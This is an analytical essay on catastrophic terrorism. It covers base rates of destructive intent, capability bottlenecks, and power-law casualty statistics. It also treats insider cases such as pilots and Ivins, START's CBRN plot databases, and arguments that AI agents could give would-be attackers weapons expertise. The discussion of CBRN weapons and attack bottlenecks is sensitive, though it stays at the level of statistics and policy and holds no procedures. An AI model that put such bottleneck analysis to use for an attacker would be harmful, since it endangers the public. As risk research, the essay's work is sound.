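# Destructive Intent, Capability and Catastrophe: The Terrorism and Weapons Record, and What AI Agents Change

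## What it means for intent or capability to be the limit

Catastrophic terrorism is violence by non-state actors (people or groups not acting under a state's direction) that kills on the scale of a war or an epidemic. It has been very rare. Violent non-state actors carry out attacks every year, and most of these attacks kill few people or none. A small number have involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, usually on a small scale.

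Attacks that cause mass death may be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit them, or because some people want to but cannot. Both could be true. A new technology that makes destruction easier adds little danger if almost nobody wants to kill on that scale, but it could add a great deal if difficulty is what has held people back. The technology at issue today is artificial intelligence, especially AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human direction.

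### Terms

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" and capability as the means to achieve one. It distinguishes an adversary, who may have the intent to do harm without the capability, from a threat, which has both.

That definition of intent is too loose for mass killing, because it covers both a teenager who posts a violent fantasy and a man who spends years on a plot. Serious destructive intent is a settled aim to kill very large numbers of people, shown through planning or effort, not just words. Omnicidal intent, the aim of killing everyone or ending civilisation, is the extreme case. An attempt begins when someone acts on such an aim, even if the act harms nobody.

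A catastrophe is an event that kills very large numbers of people, but writers set the threshold differently. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "civilisational devastation" as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a halving of world output that lasts over a decade. Others who write about AI and weapons mean deaths in the millions, far below Bostrom's threshold.

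A capability bottleneck is something an attacker needs and lacks. The most familiar is knowledge of what to do. Hands-on skill is a separate bottleneck because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from each other, and which written instructions do not fully convey. Materials may be scarce, expensive or guarded, although an insider, someone whose job already gives access to them, has an advantage. People are a bottleneck when the work is too much for a lone actor, a person who plans an attack without direction from a group or state. Secrecy becomes harder to keep as a plot takes longer and involves more people. The last bottleneck is delivery, since the weapon must still work when it reaches its victims.

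### The arithmetic of willing and able people

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a formula that is standard in risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is how much harm a successful attempt does. Terrorism analysts often call these threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the field's definitions of risk centre on those three terms.

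Suppose there are 0.001 attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is then one death a year, an average that is useful for comparing risks but doesn't describe what would happen. Almost every year would have no deaths, and about once in 10,000 years an attack would kill 10,000 people. This is one reason a long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety.

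Attempts come from people who are both willing and able, and there can be very few of them even when neither group is tiny. In an invented population of 10 million, one person in a million is willing each year to attempt mass killing, which makes 10 people. One in 10,000 is able to, which makes 1,000. If the two traits are independent, so that a willing person is as likely as anyone else to be able, the overlap is 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.001 people a year, which is one person every thousand years.

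If a hundred times as many people were able, the overlap would rise to 0.1 a year, or one person a decade. If everyone were able, it would reach its maximum of 10 a year, because only 10 people were willing. If willing and able people turn up at random, the chance of at least one appearing in a given period is 1 − e^(−yearly overlap × years). Over ten years, that chance is about 1 per cent in the original population and 63 per cent after the hundredfold increase, and it is practically certain that one will appear if everyone is able.

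In this example, intent sets the ceiling, and capability determines how far below it the world is. But the multiplication is symmetrical, so doubling the number of willing people has the same effect as doubling the number of able ones, and if everybody became willing, the 1,000 able people would be the ceiling instead. Treating intent as the ceiling rests on a judgement that a technology can give nearly everyone an ability, whereas nothing known makes nearly everyone want mass death. Which factor limits catastrophe therefore depends on how far each can change.

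The hundredfold step also illustrates a technology that removes some barriers to capability but not others. Suppose one person in 100 has the knowledge and skill, and one in 100 of those also has the materials, helpers, secrecy and means of delivery. That gives the original 1 in 10,000. If a technology gave everyone the knowledge and skill, one person in 100 would be capable, and the overlap would rise to 0.1, not the 10 it would reach if everyone were capable. Kempkey and colleagues observe that knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only barrier for attackers, so this middle case is more realistic than the one where everyone is capable.

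Bostrom describes the same structure with a thought experiment about what would have followed if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common household materials. He concludes that many cities would have been destroyed, even with no change in human nature. Any randomly chosen person has a small chance of having a motive, whether hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, so a very large number of able people would include many attackers. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". A one-in-a-million motive is not alarming while only a handful of actors can do the damage, but once enough actors can, some of them will have that motive.

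The more severe an attack can be, the fewer people need to have both the intent and the capability for a catastrophe to happen. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well survive if a team of five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device with a year's work. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would be destroyed within a few years, because one success would be enough.

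The number of people willing to cause a catastrophe can also change. Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes shrinking this "apocalyptic residual" through deradicalisation. Bostrom sees only limited promise in changing people's motives, and he is right about his own scenarios, because if billions of people were able to cause a catastrophe, cutting the willing by nine-tenths would still leave far too many. If few people were able, the same cut would reduce the danger tenfold, as much as any technical control of equal strength could.

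One difficulty with the formula is that changing one term can change the others. DHS warns that where human choice is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. A person who learns that an attack would probably work also has more reason to try it, so a rise in the success rate can raise the attempt rate. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such formulas can misdirect spending on protection against terrorists.

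Kempkey and colleagues run into this difficulty. They judge that fighters who learn skills in war zones will succeed more often but won't attempt more attacks, because training does not change motivation. They then judge that AI help with planning may increase both attempts and the success rate, because it widens the pool of capable people. Both judgements can hold only if the fighters were going to attack anyway and the AI users were not. That may be true, but it is an assumption about intent.

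### The argument that AI could join two separate groups

The best-known argument for worrying about AI and mass killing starts from the fact that few people today are both willing and able to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky made it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which proposes that AI developers commit in advance to safeguards that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous capability. He wrote that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer have both the expertise and the desire to use it. If an AI model could act as an expert adviser, anyone with access to the model could draw on that expertise.

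Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people, roughly one in 270,000 worldwide, could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. He adds that others might put the number lower, and causing a catastrophe with a virus takes much more than assembling it.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument as a claim that there is "little to no overlap" between people who know how to make a bioweapon and people who wish to make and use one. This is a stronger claim than Karnofsky's. The overlap of two groups is smaller than either group unless one lies wholly inside the other, so his version would hold even if skill and malice were unrelated.

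In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei goes further and suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable AI models. He argues that a person able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person has little reason to kill strangers at great risk to himself. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill lacks the training and the patience. A sufficiently capable AI would break the correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a virologist with a doctorate. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably could not yet do this. By January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through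 the whole process.

Amodei himself names the obvious exceptions to the idea that skill and restraint go together. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, worked in biodefence. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with scientific training. These cases prove that some skilled people are willing to kill, but they cannot establish how many, since people remember such cases because they are unusual.

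Evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated seems to count against Amodei's argument. He replies that this is a selection effect. If an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, even if few people with the motive do. This reply is sound for sophisticated attacks, but it explains less about the education of terrorists who used guns or simple bombs, since a poorly educated attacker could have managed those attacks just as well. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what share of all people with serious destructive intent have high ability, including those who failed and those who never tried, and nobody has a list of them.

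Groups have a separate reason for restraint. A large organisation has the money and members that a loner lacks, but Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate killing would put at risk. This restrains some groups but not all. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

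The correlation between willingness and ability matters less than the dispute might suggest. The table uses the same invented population, with 10 willing people a year, and shows how many of them are also able under different assumptions about that correlation.

| Share of all people who are able | Willing people a tenth as likely to be able | Equally likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
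| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Amodei is right about the correlation, the world starts out safer, but the overlap grows 100,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, compared with 1,000-fold if willing people tend to be skilled. The bottom row is the same either way, so his argument doesn't depend on its psychological premise. It requires a supply of people who are willing but currently unable, and an AI that removes enough of their bottlenecks to matter. Karnofsky concedes that tight control of key materials and technologies could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

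It also depends on those people taking up the opportunity, and Amodei considers the possibility that they would not to be the best objection to his own view. Disturbed individuals may find biological weapons unappealing because the attacker may well catch the disease, the weapons do not suit the military-style fantasies many of them have, and particular victims are hard to target. Most of them may also be unable to sustain months of careful work, even with an AI guiding each step. He also notes that killers copy one another. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and no change in technology explains the shift. If so, someone willing to kill by one method may not be willing to kill by another, and it would be a mistake to count every would-be mass shooter as a would-be bioterrorist.

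Amodei answers that this is flimsy protection because fashions in violence change, committed terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience, and a rare motive "only has to materialize once". The last point needs a timescale, because a motive that materializes once a decade is far more dangerous than one that does so once in a thousand years. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but is concerned about the total risk across millions of people over a few years. The need for patience also gives less protection against AI agents than against AI advisers, because an adviser leaves the months of work to the user, while an agent could do part of it.

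### Why few attempts do not prove little intent

All of this depends on how many people are willing, which is very hard to observe because people mostly do not attempt what they believe is impossible. Someone who would kill a million people if he could, but is sure he cannot, may do nothing and leave no trace, or he may pick up a rifle and be recorded as an ordinary murderer.

The population of 10 million described earlier has 10 willing people a year, of whom one in 10,000 is able. A second population of the same size might have 1,000 willing people a year, of whom only one in a million is able. Each has 0.001 people a year who are both willing and able, so both historical records would show almost no attacks. If everyone then became able, the first population would face 10 potential attackers a year and the second 1,000. A base rate, meaning how often an event has happened among a defined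 population over a defined time, measures intent and capability multiplied together, so separating the two requires further evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from violence that requires little skill, such as shootings and stabbings. Because almost anyone can carry out these attacks, their number is a better guide to how many people are willing to commit them than it is for attacks that take more skill. But it is not known how many people who want to kill their classmates would come to want to kill a whole city. Threats and manifestos overstate how many people would attempt mass killing, since far more people talk about it than work towards it. Failed attempts are better evidence than either because they were made despite the difficulty, although the police and the public learn of only some of them.

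The number of people with destructive intent can also change. Bostrom suggests that a method of destruction becomes more tempting once somebody has used it and its use is widely known, so some future attackers may have no destructive aim today. Even a careful count of people who now have serious destructive intent would miss them.

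## How many people and groups have wanted mass death

Surveys can't identify everyone who would kill a whole city if they could, so researchers count people who announce such an aim, people who kill with guns and bombs, and people whose jobs already give them control over many lives. They usually turn these counts into base rates using person-years. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so a thousand pilots who each fly for ten years contribute 10,000 person-years.

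### People who said they wanted it

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to destroy humanity, whether from despair, delusion or some private belief. They infer this from the size of the population, and nobody has counted such people. Groups with this aim are rarer because their members have to share it, and few shared beliefs lead to it. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the three ideologies they think could most plausibly do so.

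They call one of them cathartic utopianism, the belief that the present world is corrupt and must end so that a better one can follow. Their examples are Aum Shinrikyo, the American far-right group called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, and the UFO religion Heaven's Gate. Aum attacked strangers, while 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997 and harmed nobody outside the group. The danger comes from believers who think they must bring about the end themselves, not from those who only prepare for it.

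Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can live. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto compares humans to a virus. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself if he could press a button that killed millions. A 1989 item in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research into a virus that would kill only humans, but its mocking tone makes it hard to know how serious the author was. Theodore Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial civilisation but not the species. A group called RISE planned to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen revolutionaries, so it could not use any method that would leave the planet uninhabitable.

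Strong negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering matters above all else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that it seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end all suffering by painlessly ending all life. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted the position.

Only three groups on the list, Aum, RISE and the Covenant, went beyond words towards killing large numbers of strangers. Linkola only talked, and Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years by a method that could never have ended civilisation. If each of the three groups had ten members committed to the plan, which is a guess, that makes 30 people since 1970. The world has accumulated about 310 billion person-years in that time, so the rate is roughly one person per 10 billion person-years. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because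 Kallenborn and Ackerman were illustrating a typology rather than counting every case, and people who plan quietly and give up leave nothing to count.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction in the near to medium term. These few groups, at least, wanted to cause a catastrophe but failed.

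"Nihilistic violent extremism", a newer category, is harder to classify. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told Congress that the bureau had more than 1,474 open cases of it, up about 85 per cent that year, according to IANS's *FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026). He described these extremists as hostile to society and eager to destabilise it through chaos and destruction, which sounds close to omnicidal intent, but much of the conduct does not show that intent. The investigations overlap with online networks such as 764, whose members befriend children and then blackmail them into harmful acts. The FBI cautions that some members take part for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging.

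The trend is also uncertain. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, reports that in December 2025 the FBI had more than 350 investigations tied to the group 764 and other nihilistic groups. A rise of 85 per cent to 1,474 implies a starting point near 800, so the two counts probably cover different sets of cases. The United States has about 340 million people, so 1,474 cases come to about four open FBI investigations per million, which does not measure how many Americans want mass death.

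### How many people terrorists kill

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. In an early release of the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from news reports, about 1 per cent of attacks killed 25 or more people, according to Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*. Of 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005, only 39 per cent had killed anyone.

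Recent figures look similar. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) records 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths worldwide in 2025, an average of fewer than two deaths per attack. One attack in 2025 killed more than 100 people, compared with five such attacks in 2024. Four organisations (Islamic State, al-Shabaab, the Pakistani Taliban and the Sahel group JNIM) caused 70 per cent of the deaths. All four are fighting insurgencies. Only 1 per cent of deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict.

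The attacks that matter most here are far deadlier than the average. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyses 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. These attacks killed a mean of 4.35 people, but 547 of them killed at least 12, and the largest, on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that events many times larger than the average are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict.

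Above about ten deaths, the data fit a power law:

P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^−(α − 1)

Here X is the number of people an attack kills, and α, the scaling exponent, is about 2.4. Each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll therefore makes attacks about 25 times rarer, because 10^1.4 is about 25. Between 1998 and 2007, about 8.3 per cent of deadly attacks killed ten or more people. Under the power law, about 0.33 per cent would kill 100 or more, and about 0.013 per cent would kill 1,000 or more.

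Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to calculate how likely an attack as large as September 11 had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the New York attack and fitted curves to the rest. Their basic power-law model gives each deadly attack a 0.000027 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, that makes 0.36 expected events, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 per cent. Other curves fitted the data about as well, and the full range of estimates was 11 to 35 per cent, so an attack that large was not surprising over 40 years, though it was unlikely in any given year.

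They also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021, assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. With 400 a year the chance fell to 4 to 12 per cent, and with 10,000 it rose to 64 to 94 per cent. No single attack in that decade killed as many people as September 11. That doesn't confirm the forecast, but it hardly refutes it either, since the forecast mostly put the odds below even.

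Both calculations treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned that assumption and how best to model extreme events. Attacks come in campaigns, and a campaign can change the odds of every attack in it. The exponent also varies widely from place to place. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) cites earlier estimates between 1.37 and 5.21 for conflicts and terrorism around the world. With an exponent of 2, a tenfold larger attack is ten times rarer, and with an exponent of 3 it is a hundred times rarer, so a small error in the exponent causes a very large error in the estimated odds of the largest attacks.

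The deadliest attacks, those in the tail, were not necessarily carried out by the people who wanted the most deaths. A death toll depends on intent, skill, weapon and luck, and the curve can't be used to separate them. A bomber who kills three people may have hoped to kill 300. Clauset and colleagues argue that large attacks need no different kind of explanation from small ones, since one curve describes both. The fusion-fission model produces a similar curve from the way fighters gather into larger groups and scatter again, without any assumption about how many deaths they want.

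The power law also cannot be extended to catastrophic attacks. It implies that, with 2,000 deadly attacks a year, an attack that killed a million people would happen about once in 70,000 years. But that assumes the curve continues to more than 350 times the size of the largest attack in the data, and most of those data come from guns and explosives, which cannot kill a million people at once. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size.

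### Whether terrorists want many people dead

Most attacks may be small because most terrorists want them small. In 1975 Brian Michael Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told an audience at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Jenkins was trying to work out whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons. He thought the weapons' appeal lay in the fear that the word "nuclear" produces, so he considered an alarming hoax the most likely threat.

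His view fit the groups he had in mind. *Catastrophe Update* points out that the IRA, the Basque group ETA and Italy's Red Brigades had not killed in large numbers. Some bombers of the period telephoned warnings. A group with a political cause needs sympathisers, and a massacre could drive them away.

Almost 20 years later Bruce Hoffman, who had also worked at RAND, challenged the maxim of his mentor, Jenkins. September 11 then made it look badly out of date. Rasler and Thompson (2009), in *Looking for Waves of Terrorism*, wrote that the old generalisation about terrorists avoiding too many deaths "no longer seems very accurate", though they added that terrorists have never all been alike. According to RAND's *Reflecting on the Past to Counter Future Terrorism*, Jenkins said that after September 11 no scenario seemed far-fetched enough to rule out, and that attention moved from what was happening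 to what people could imagine.

Later attacks show that the maxim does not always hold. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism*, from the Maryland group behind the Global Terrorism Database, lists 20 attacks that killed more than 100 people in 2014, 14 in 2015, and 10 each in 2016 and 2017. The Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, killed more than 1,100. Jenkins contrasted wanting many people watching with wanting many people dead, but the September 11 hijackers got both, and the number of dead was a large part of why the world watched.

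The maxim still describes groups that need public support fairly well. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* attributes part of the recent fall in African terrorism to jihadists who have taken territory and now attack civilians less in order to win them over. Lone actors have no such support to lose, so Jenkins's reason for restraint is weakest for them. They also have the least help, and by the same index's count they carried out 93 per cent of the West's deadly attacks in the past five years.

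### How often people attack at all

The number of terrorist attacks of every size sets a loose upper limit on how often people act on a wish for mass death with ordinary weapons. Between 2010 and 2019, the Global Terrorism Database recorded about 1.4 attacks a year per million people worldwide. In the EU, Britain, the United States and a few other rich countries, the rate was about 0.3 per million. Rates varied between groups, from about 60 per million among people who called themselves Northern Irish nationalists to less than 0.1 per million among environmentalists in Britain and the United States. The group sizes come from surveys of uneven quality, so small differences mean little, but a gap of more than 600-fold is too wide for survey error to explain. The low rate for environmentalists is useful context for the manifestos quoted earlier.

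Even people who told pollsters that political or religious violence is sometimes justified rarely committed it. They carried out between under 0.1 and the low tens of attacks a year per million such people, depending on the group. Most of the attackers had political goals that they could not achieve if everyone died.

Attack counts leave out people whom the police stop. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that security services in the West foiled 68 per cent of adult-only plots between 2022 and 2025, and 97 per cent of those involving minors. That suggests about three adult-only plots for each one that went ahead. In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told lawmakers that the bureau had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out terrorist attacks on American soil in 18 months (IANS, *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers*, 2026). That is about 2.2 per million Americans a year,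 more than six times the rate of actual attacks in rich countries in the 2010s. The comparison depends on how strong the evidence must be before the bureau counts somebody as a would-be attacker, and a plot to stab one person would count as much as a plot to bomb a stadium.

The terrorism data that START compiled for the State Department include only violent acts that had a political, economic, religious or social goal and sent a message to people other than the victims. These criteria could leave out someone who simply wanted everyone dead, since that person might have no message to send and would want no one to survive to receive it. Data on mass shootings fill part of this gap because researchers count the shootings whatever the motive.

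The United States had roughly 200 public mass shooters between 1966 and 2023, over about 15 billion person-years, or 0.013 per million person-years. About a quarter of them had extreme ideological interests, which partly motivated about 70 per cent of that quarter, or roughly one in six of all the shooters. Shooters with and without extremist interests had similar rates of childhood trauma, mental health problems, suicidality and criminal records, but those with such interests were more likely to kill strangers and to copy earlier killers or inspire later ones. Many of the shooters with extremist interests did not attack places or people that matched their supposed enemies.

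Most people who set out to shoot a crowd belong to none of the three ideologies that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe. Anyone watching only for apocalyptic cults and radical manifestos would miss them. It is unclear whether they would kill a whole city if they could, since many have a grievance against a particular school or workplace and no evident hostility toward humanity in general.

### People who already had the means

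All the evidence so far comes from people who had to obtain a weapon, make a plan and avoid arrest. Insiders already have daily access to a means of killing many people, so difficulty is a poor explanation when they do not use it.

The insider case that most worries biosecurity specialists is that of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who was suspected of sending the anthrax letters. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Ivins had acted alone. He had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

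If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the case shows that a vetted specialist can turn a dangerous pathogen on the public. It is much weaker evidence that he wanted mass death. The letters identified the powder as anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, warnings that someone trying to kill as many people as possible would probably have left out. Investigators suggested that he hoped to revive support for a failing anthrax vaccine programme. If so, he wanted public attention, as Jenkins would have predicted.

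Airline pilots give a better base rate because they are numerous, their access is complete and investigators study nearly every crash. Between 1990 and 2019, investigators attributed three airliner crashes to a pilot's deliberate act:

- Royal Air Maroc in 1994, with 44 deaths
- LAM Mozambique Airlines in 2013, with 33
- Germanwings in 2015, with 150

The number of airline pilots grew over those 30 years, and 200,000 is a rough average. The calculation is:

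3 crashes ÷ (200,000 pilots × 30 years) = 3 ÷ 6,000,000 = 0.5 per million pilot-years

Because there were only three events, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5. American investigators also blamed pilots for the SilkAir crash of 1997 and the EgyptAir crash of 1999, but Indonesian and Egyptian authorities did not accept those conclusions. Counting both crashes raises the rate to about 0.8. Adding Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in 2014, would raise it to 1, but investigators could not determine why it was lost.

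These pilots are poor examples of serious destructive intent, because they seem mainly to have wanted to die and to have been willing to kill everyone on board in the process. But airlines screen pilots for mental illness, and people with steady careers have more to live for than most, so the rate in the general population could be higher.

Health workers can kill without special equipment and with little chance that anyone will suspect murder. The official inquiry found that the British doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, more than any single terrorist attack killed in 2025. A German court convicted the nurse Niels Högel of 85 murders in 2019. If Britain had about 100,000 doctors in Shipman's time, he represents one case in 2.3 million doctor-years, or 0.4 per million. This rate is uncertain, because choosing Britain and those years on account of Shipman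 biases it upward, while any killers who escaped detection bias it downward. Shipman and Högel killed their patients one at a time over years, and working in a hospital does not give someone the opportunity to kill a very large number of people at once.

### When nobody has done it

No airline pilot in those 30 years appears to have flown a passenger aircraft he was in charge of into a crowded place on the ground, the kind of act that would matter most. This does not show that the rate is zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur during the period observed.

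Statisticians handle this by asking how high the true rate could be without making the absence of events surprising. If the rate is r and the observation covers N person-years, the expected number of events is rN, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. So the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

r ≤ 3 ÷ N

For pilots, N is 6 million, and the bound is 0.5 per million pilot-years. The rate for deliberate crashes is also 0.5, but that is an estimate from three events. The bound is the highest rate that is plausible given that no events occurred, and the true rate could be far lower.

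The bound is much looser for people who handle dangerous pathogens. About 10,000 people in the United States have government approval to work with the most tightly regulated ones. If 10,000 people had such access for 20 years and none tried to start an epidemic, N would be 200,000 and the bound would be 15 per million person-years, which is 30 times the pilots' crash rate. Lowering the bound to one per million would take 300 years without an attempt by a workforce of the same size. There are too few laboratory staff for us to learn much from their good conduct about an intent this rare.

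### The range the evidence allows

The table puts the main rates on one scale. Some rates count people and others count attacks, which may involve one person or dozens, so only large differences are meaningful.

| What is counted | Events | Person-years | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of groups that worked towards ending humanity or civilisation, since 1970 | about 30 people (a guess) | 310 billion | 0.0001 |
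| Terrorist attacks that killed more than 100, 2014–2017 | 54 | 30 billion | 0.002 |
| US public mass shooters, 1966–2023 | about 200 | 15 billion | 0.013 |
| Deliberate crashes by airline pilots, 1990–2019 | 3 | 6 million | 0.5 |
| All terrorist attacks, 2010–2019 | about 100,000 | 74 billion | 1.4 |

Counting every manifesto overstates how many people and groups have wanted mass death, but counting only the groups that acted leaves out those who wanted it and never tried because they thought it was hopeless. Counting terrorist attacks of all sizes greatly overstates the number, since most attackers kill nobody and want something other than mass death. Attacks that kill more than 100 people are a better measure, but their perpetrators are mostly insurgent armies whose aims stop well short of ending civilisation.

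Estimates based on insiders are the most likely to understate how common serious destructive intent is, because employers have screened insiders and they have careers to lose. These estimates can also overstate it when a pilot who kills passengers mainly wanted to die. The rate among pilots is about 40 times that of American mass shooters, which might mean that more people kill when they already have the means, or only that suicide is much more common than a wish to massacre strangers.

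The evidence is consistent with between about one person per 10 billion and one per million developing serious destructive intent each year. The top of that range matches the one-in-a-million motive in Bostrom's argument, but it assumes that nearly every terrorist or murderous pilot would destroy a city if they could. A rate below that of mass shooters seems more likely, because probably only some of the people who chose to kill many strangers would have wanted to kill on a far larger scale. Among 8 billion people, the bottom of the range means roughly one new person a year, the mass shooters' rate about 100, and the top 8,000.

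## What databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots show

Most estimates of how many people want to cause mass death are based on people who used guns, bombs or aircraft. Far fewer people have tried to use CBRN weapons, but their cases are more informative because records of failed plots can show how far the plotters got as well as what they wanted. START at the University of Maryland has the largest public collection of these records.

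### How START builds its databases

START's researchers use only public material, such as news reports and court records. They have no access to restricted government files and don't interview investigators. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes three databases:

- The event database covers plots and attacks since 1990 by violent non-state actors with an ideological motive.
- The actor database describes individuals, both ideological and criminal, and goes back to 1932.
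- The criminal database, a prototype, covers events with no ideological motive, mostly from 2014 to 2023.

The event database is START's revised and renamed version of POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors). Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced POICN in *Pick Your POICN* because most research on CBRN terrorism relied on theory or a few famous cases. At the time, it held 517 events. START has also merged two older files on individuals into the actor database.

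An event qualifies if it was a deliberate act, plan or threat of violence, including against property, by people acting independently of any state. They may have had weapons or training from a government, as long as the government was not directing the operation. In Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, the lowest category of plot begins with a group discussing whether to seek a CBRN agent, so a discussion counts as one event, just as a nerve gas attack does. START classifies events by the agent the plotters intended to use, so a plan for a nerve agent that produced only a common poison still counts as a nerve agent plot.

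Public sources vary a lot in quality. Ackerman and Pinson (2022), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, complain that datasets like these rarely explain how credible their sources are, and propose rating each case, source and variable so that other researchers can exclude doubtful ones. Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, had done something similar with a forerunner of the actor database, which listed individuals and groups. They removed 52 doubtful perpetrators, leaving 163, and their findings on how far perpetrators got hardly changed. Weak sourcing therefore probably doesn't explain those findings, though the check can't correct for plots that no source reported.

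### Few attacks and few deaths

Binder counts 593 events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents between 1990 and 2024. In 284 of them, someone carried out or attempted an attack, and the other 309 ended before an attempt. The agents killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. Binder thinks the true totals are higher because public sources give no casualty count for some attacks.

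Those 546 deaths over 35 years are about a tenth of the number that terrorism of all kinds caused in 2025 alone. They average 1.9 per attack, almost exactly the average for all terrorist attacks in 2025. CBRN weapons used by non-state actors have so far been no deadlier, on average, than the usual guns and bombs. Attacks with them are also rare, and *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) reports that they made up 433 of the 181,691 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2017, or about one in 420.

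The world's population lived roughly 236 billion person-years between 1990 and 2024, so 593 events come to about 0.0025 per million person-years. Terrorist attacks of all kinds were more than 500 times as common in the 2010s. The rate of 0.0025 overstates how common serious destructive intent is, because the events include idle discussions, attacks on property and plans to poison one person.

NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, interpreted POICN's 517 cases differently, writing that many were "believed to have been attempts to deploy WMD-scale attacks", meaning attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Some certainly were, but the total can't show how many because POICN's threshold for including a plot is so low.

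Chemical agents featured in 77 per cent of the 593 events, biological agents in 22 per cent, radiological material in about 10 per cent and attempts to get nuclear material in 3 per cent (some plotters considered more than one). About half of the chemical events reached an attack or attempt, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. Only 28 attacks or attempts used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins don't multiply or pass from person to person, so none of these recent cases could have started an epidemic.

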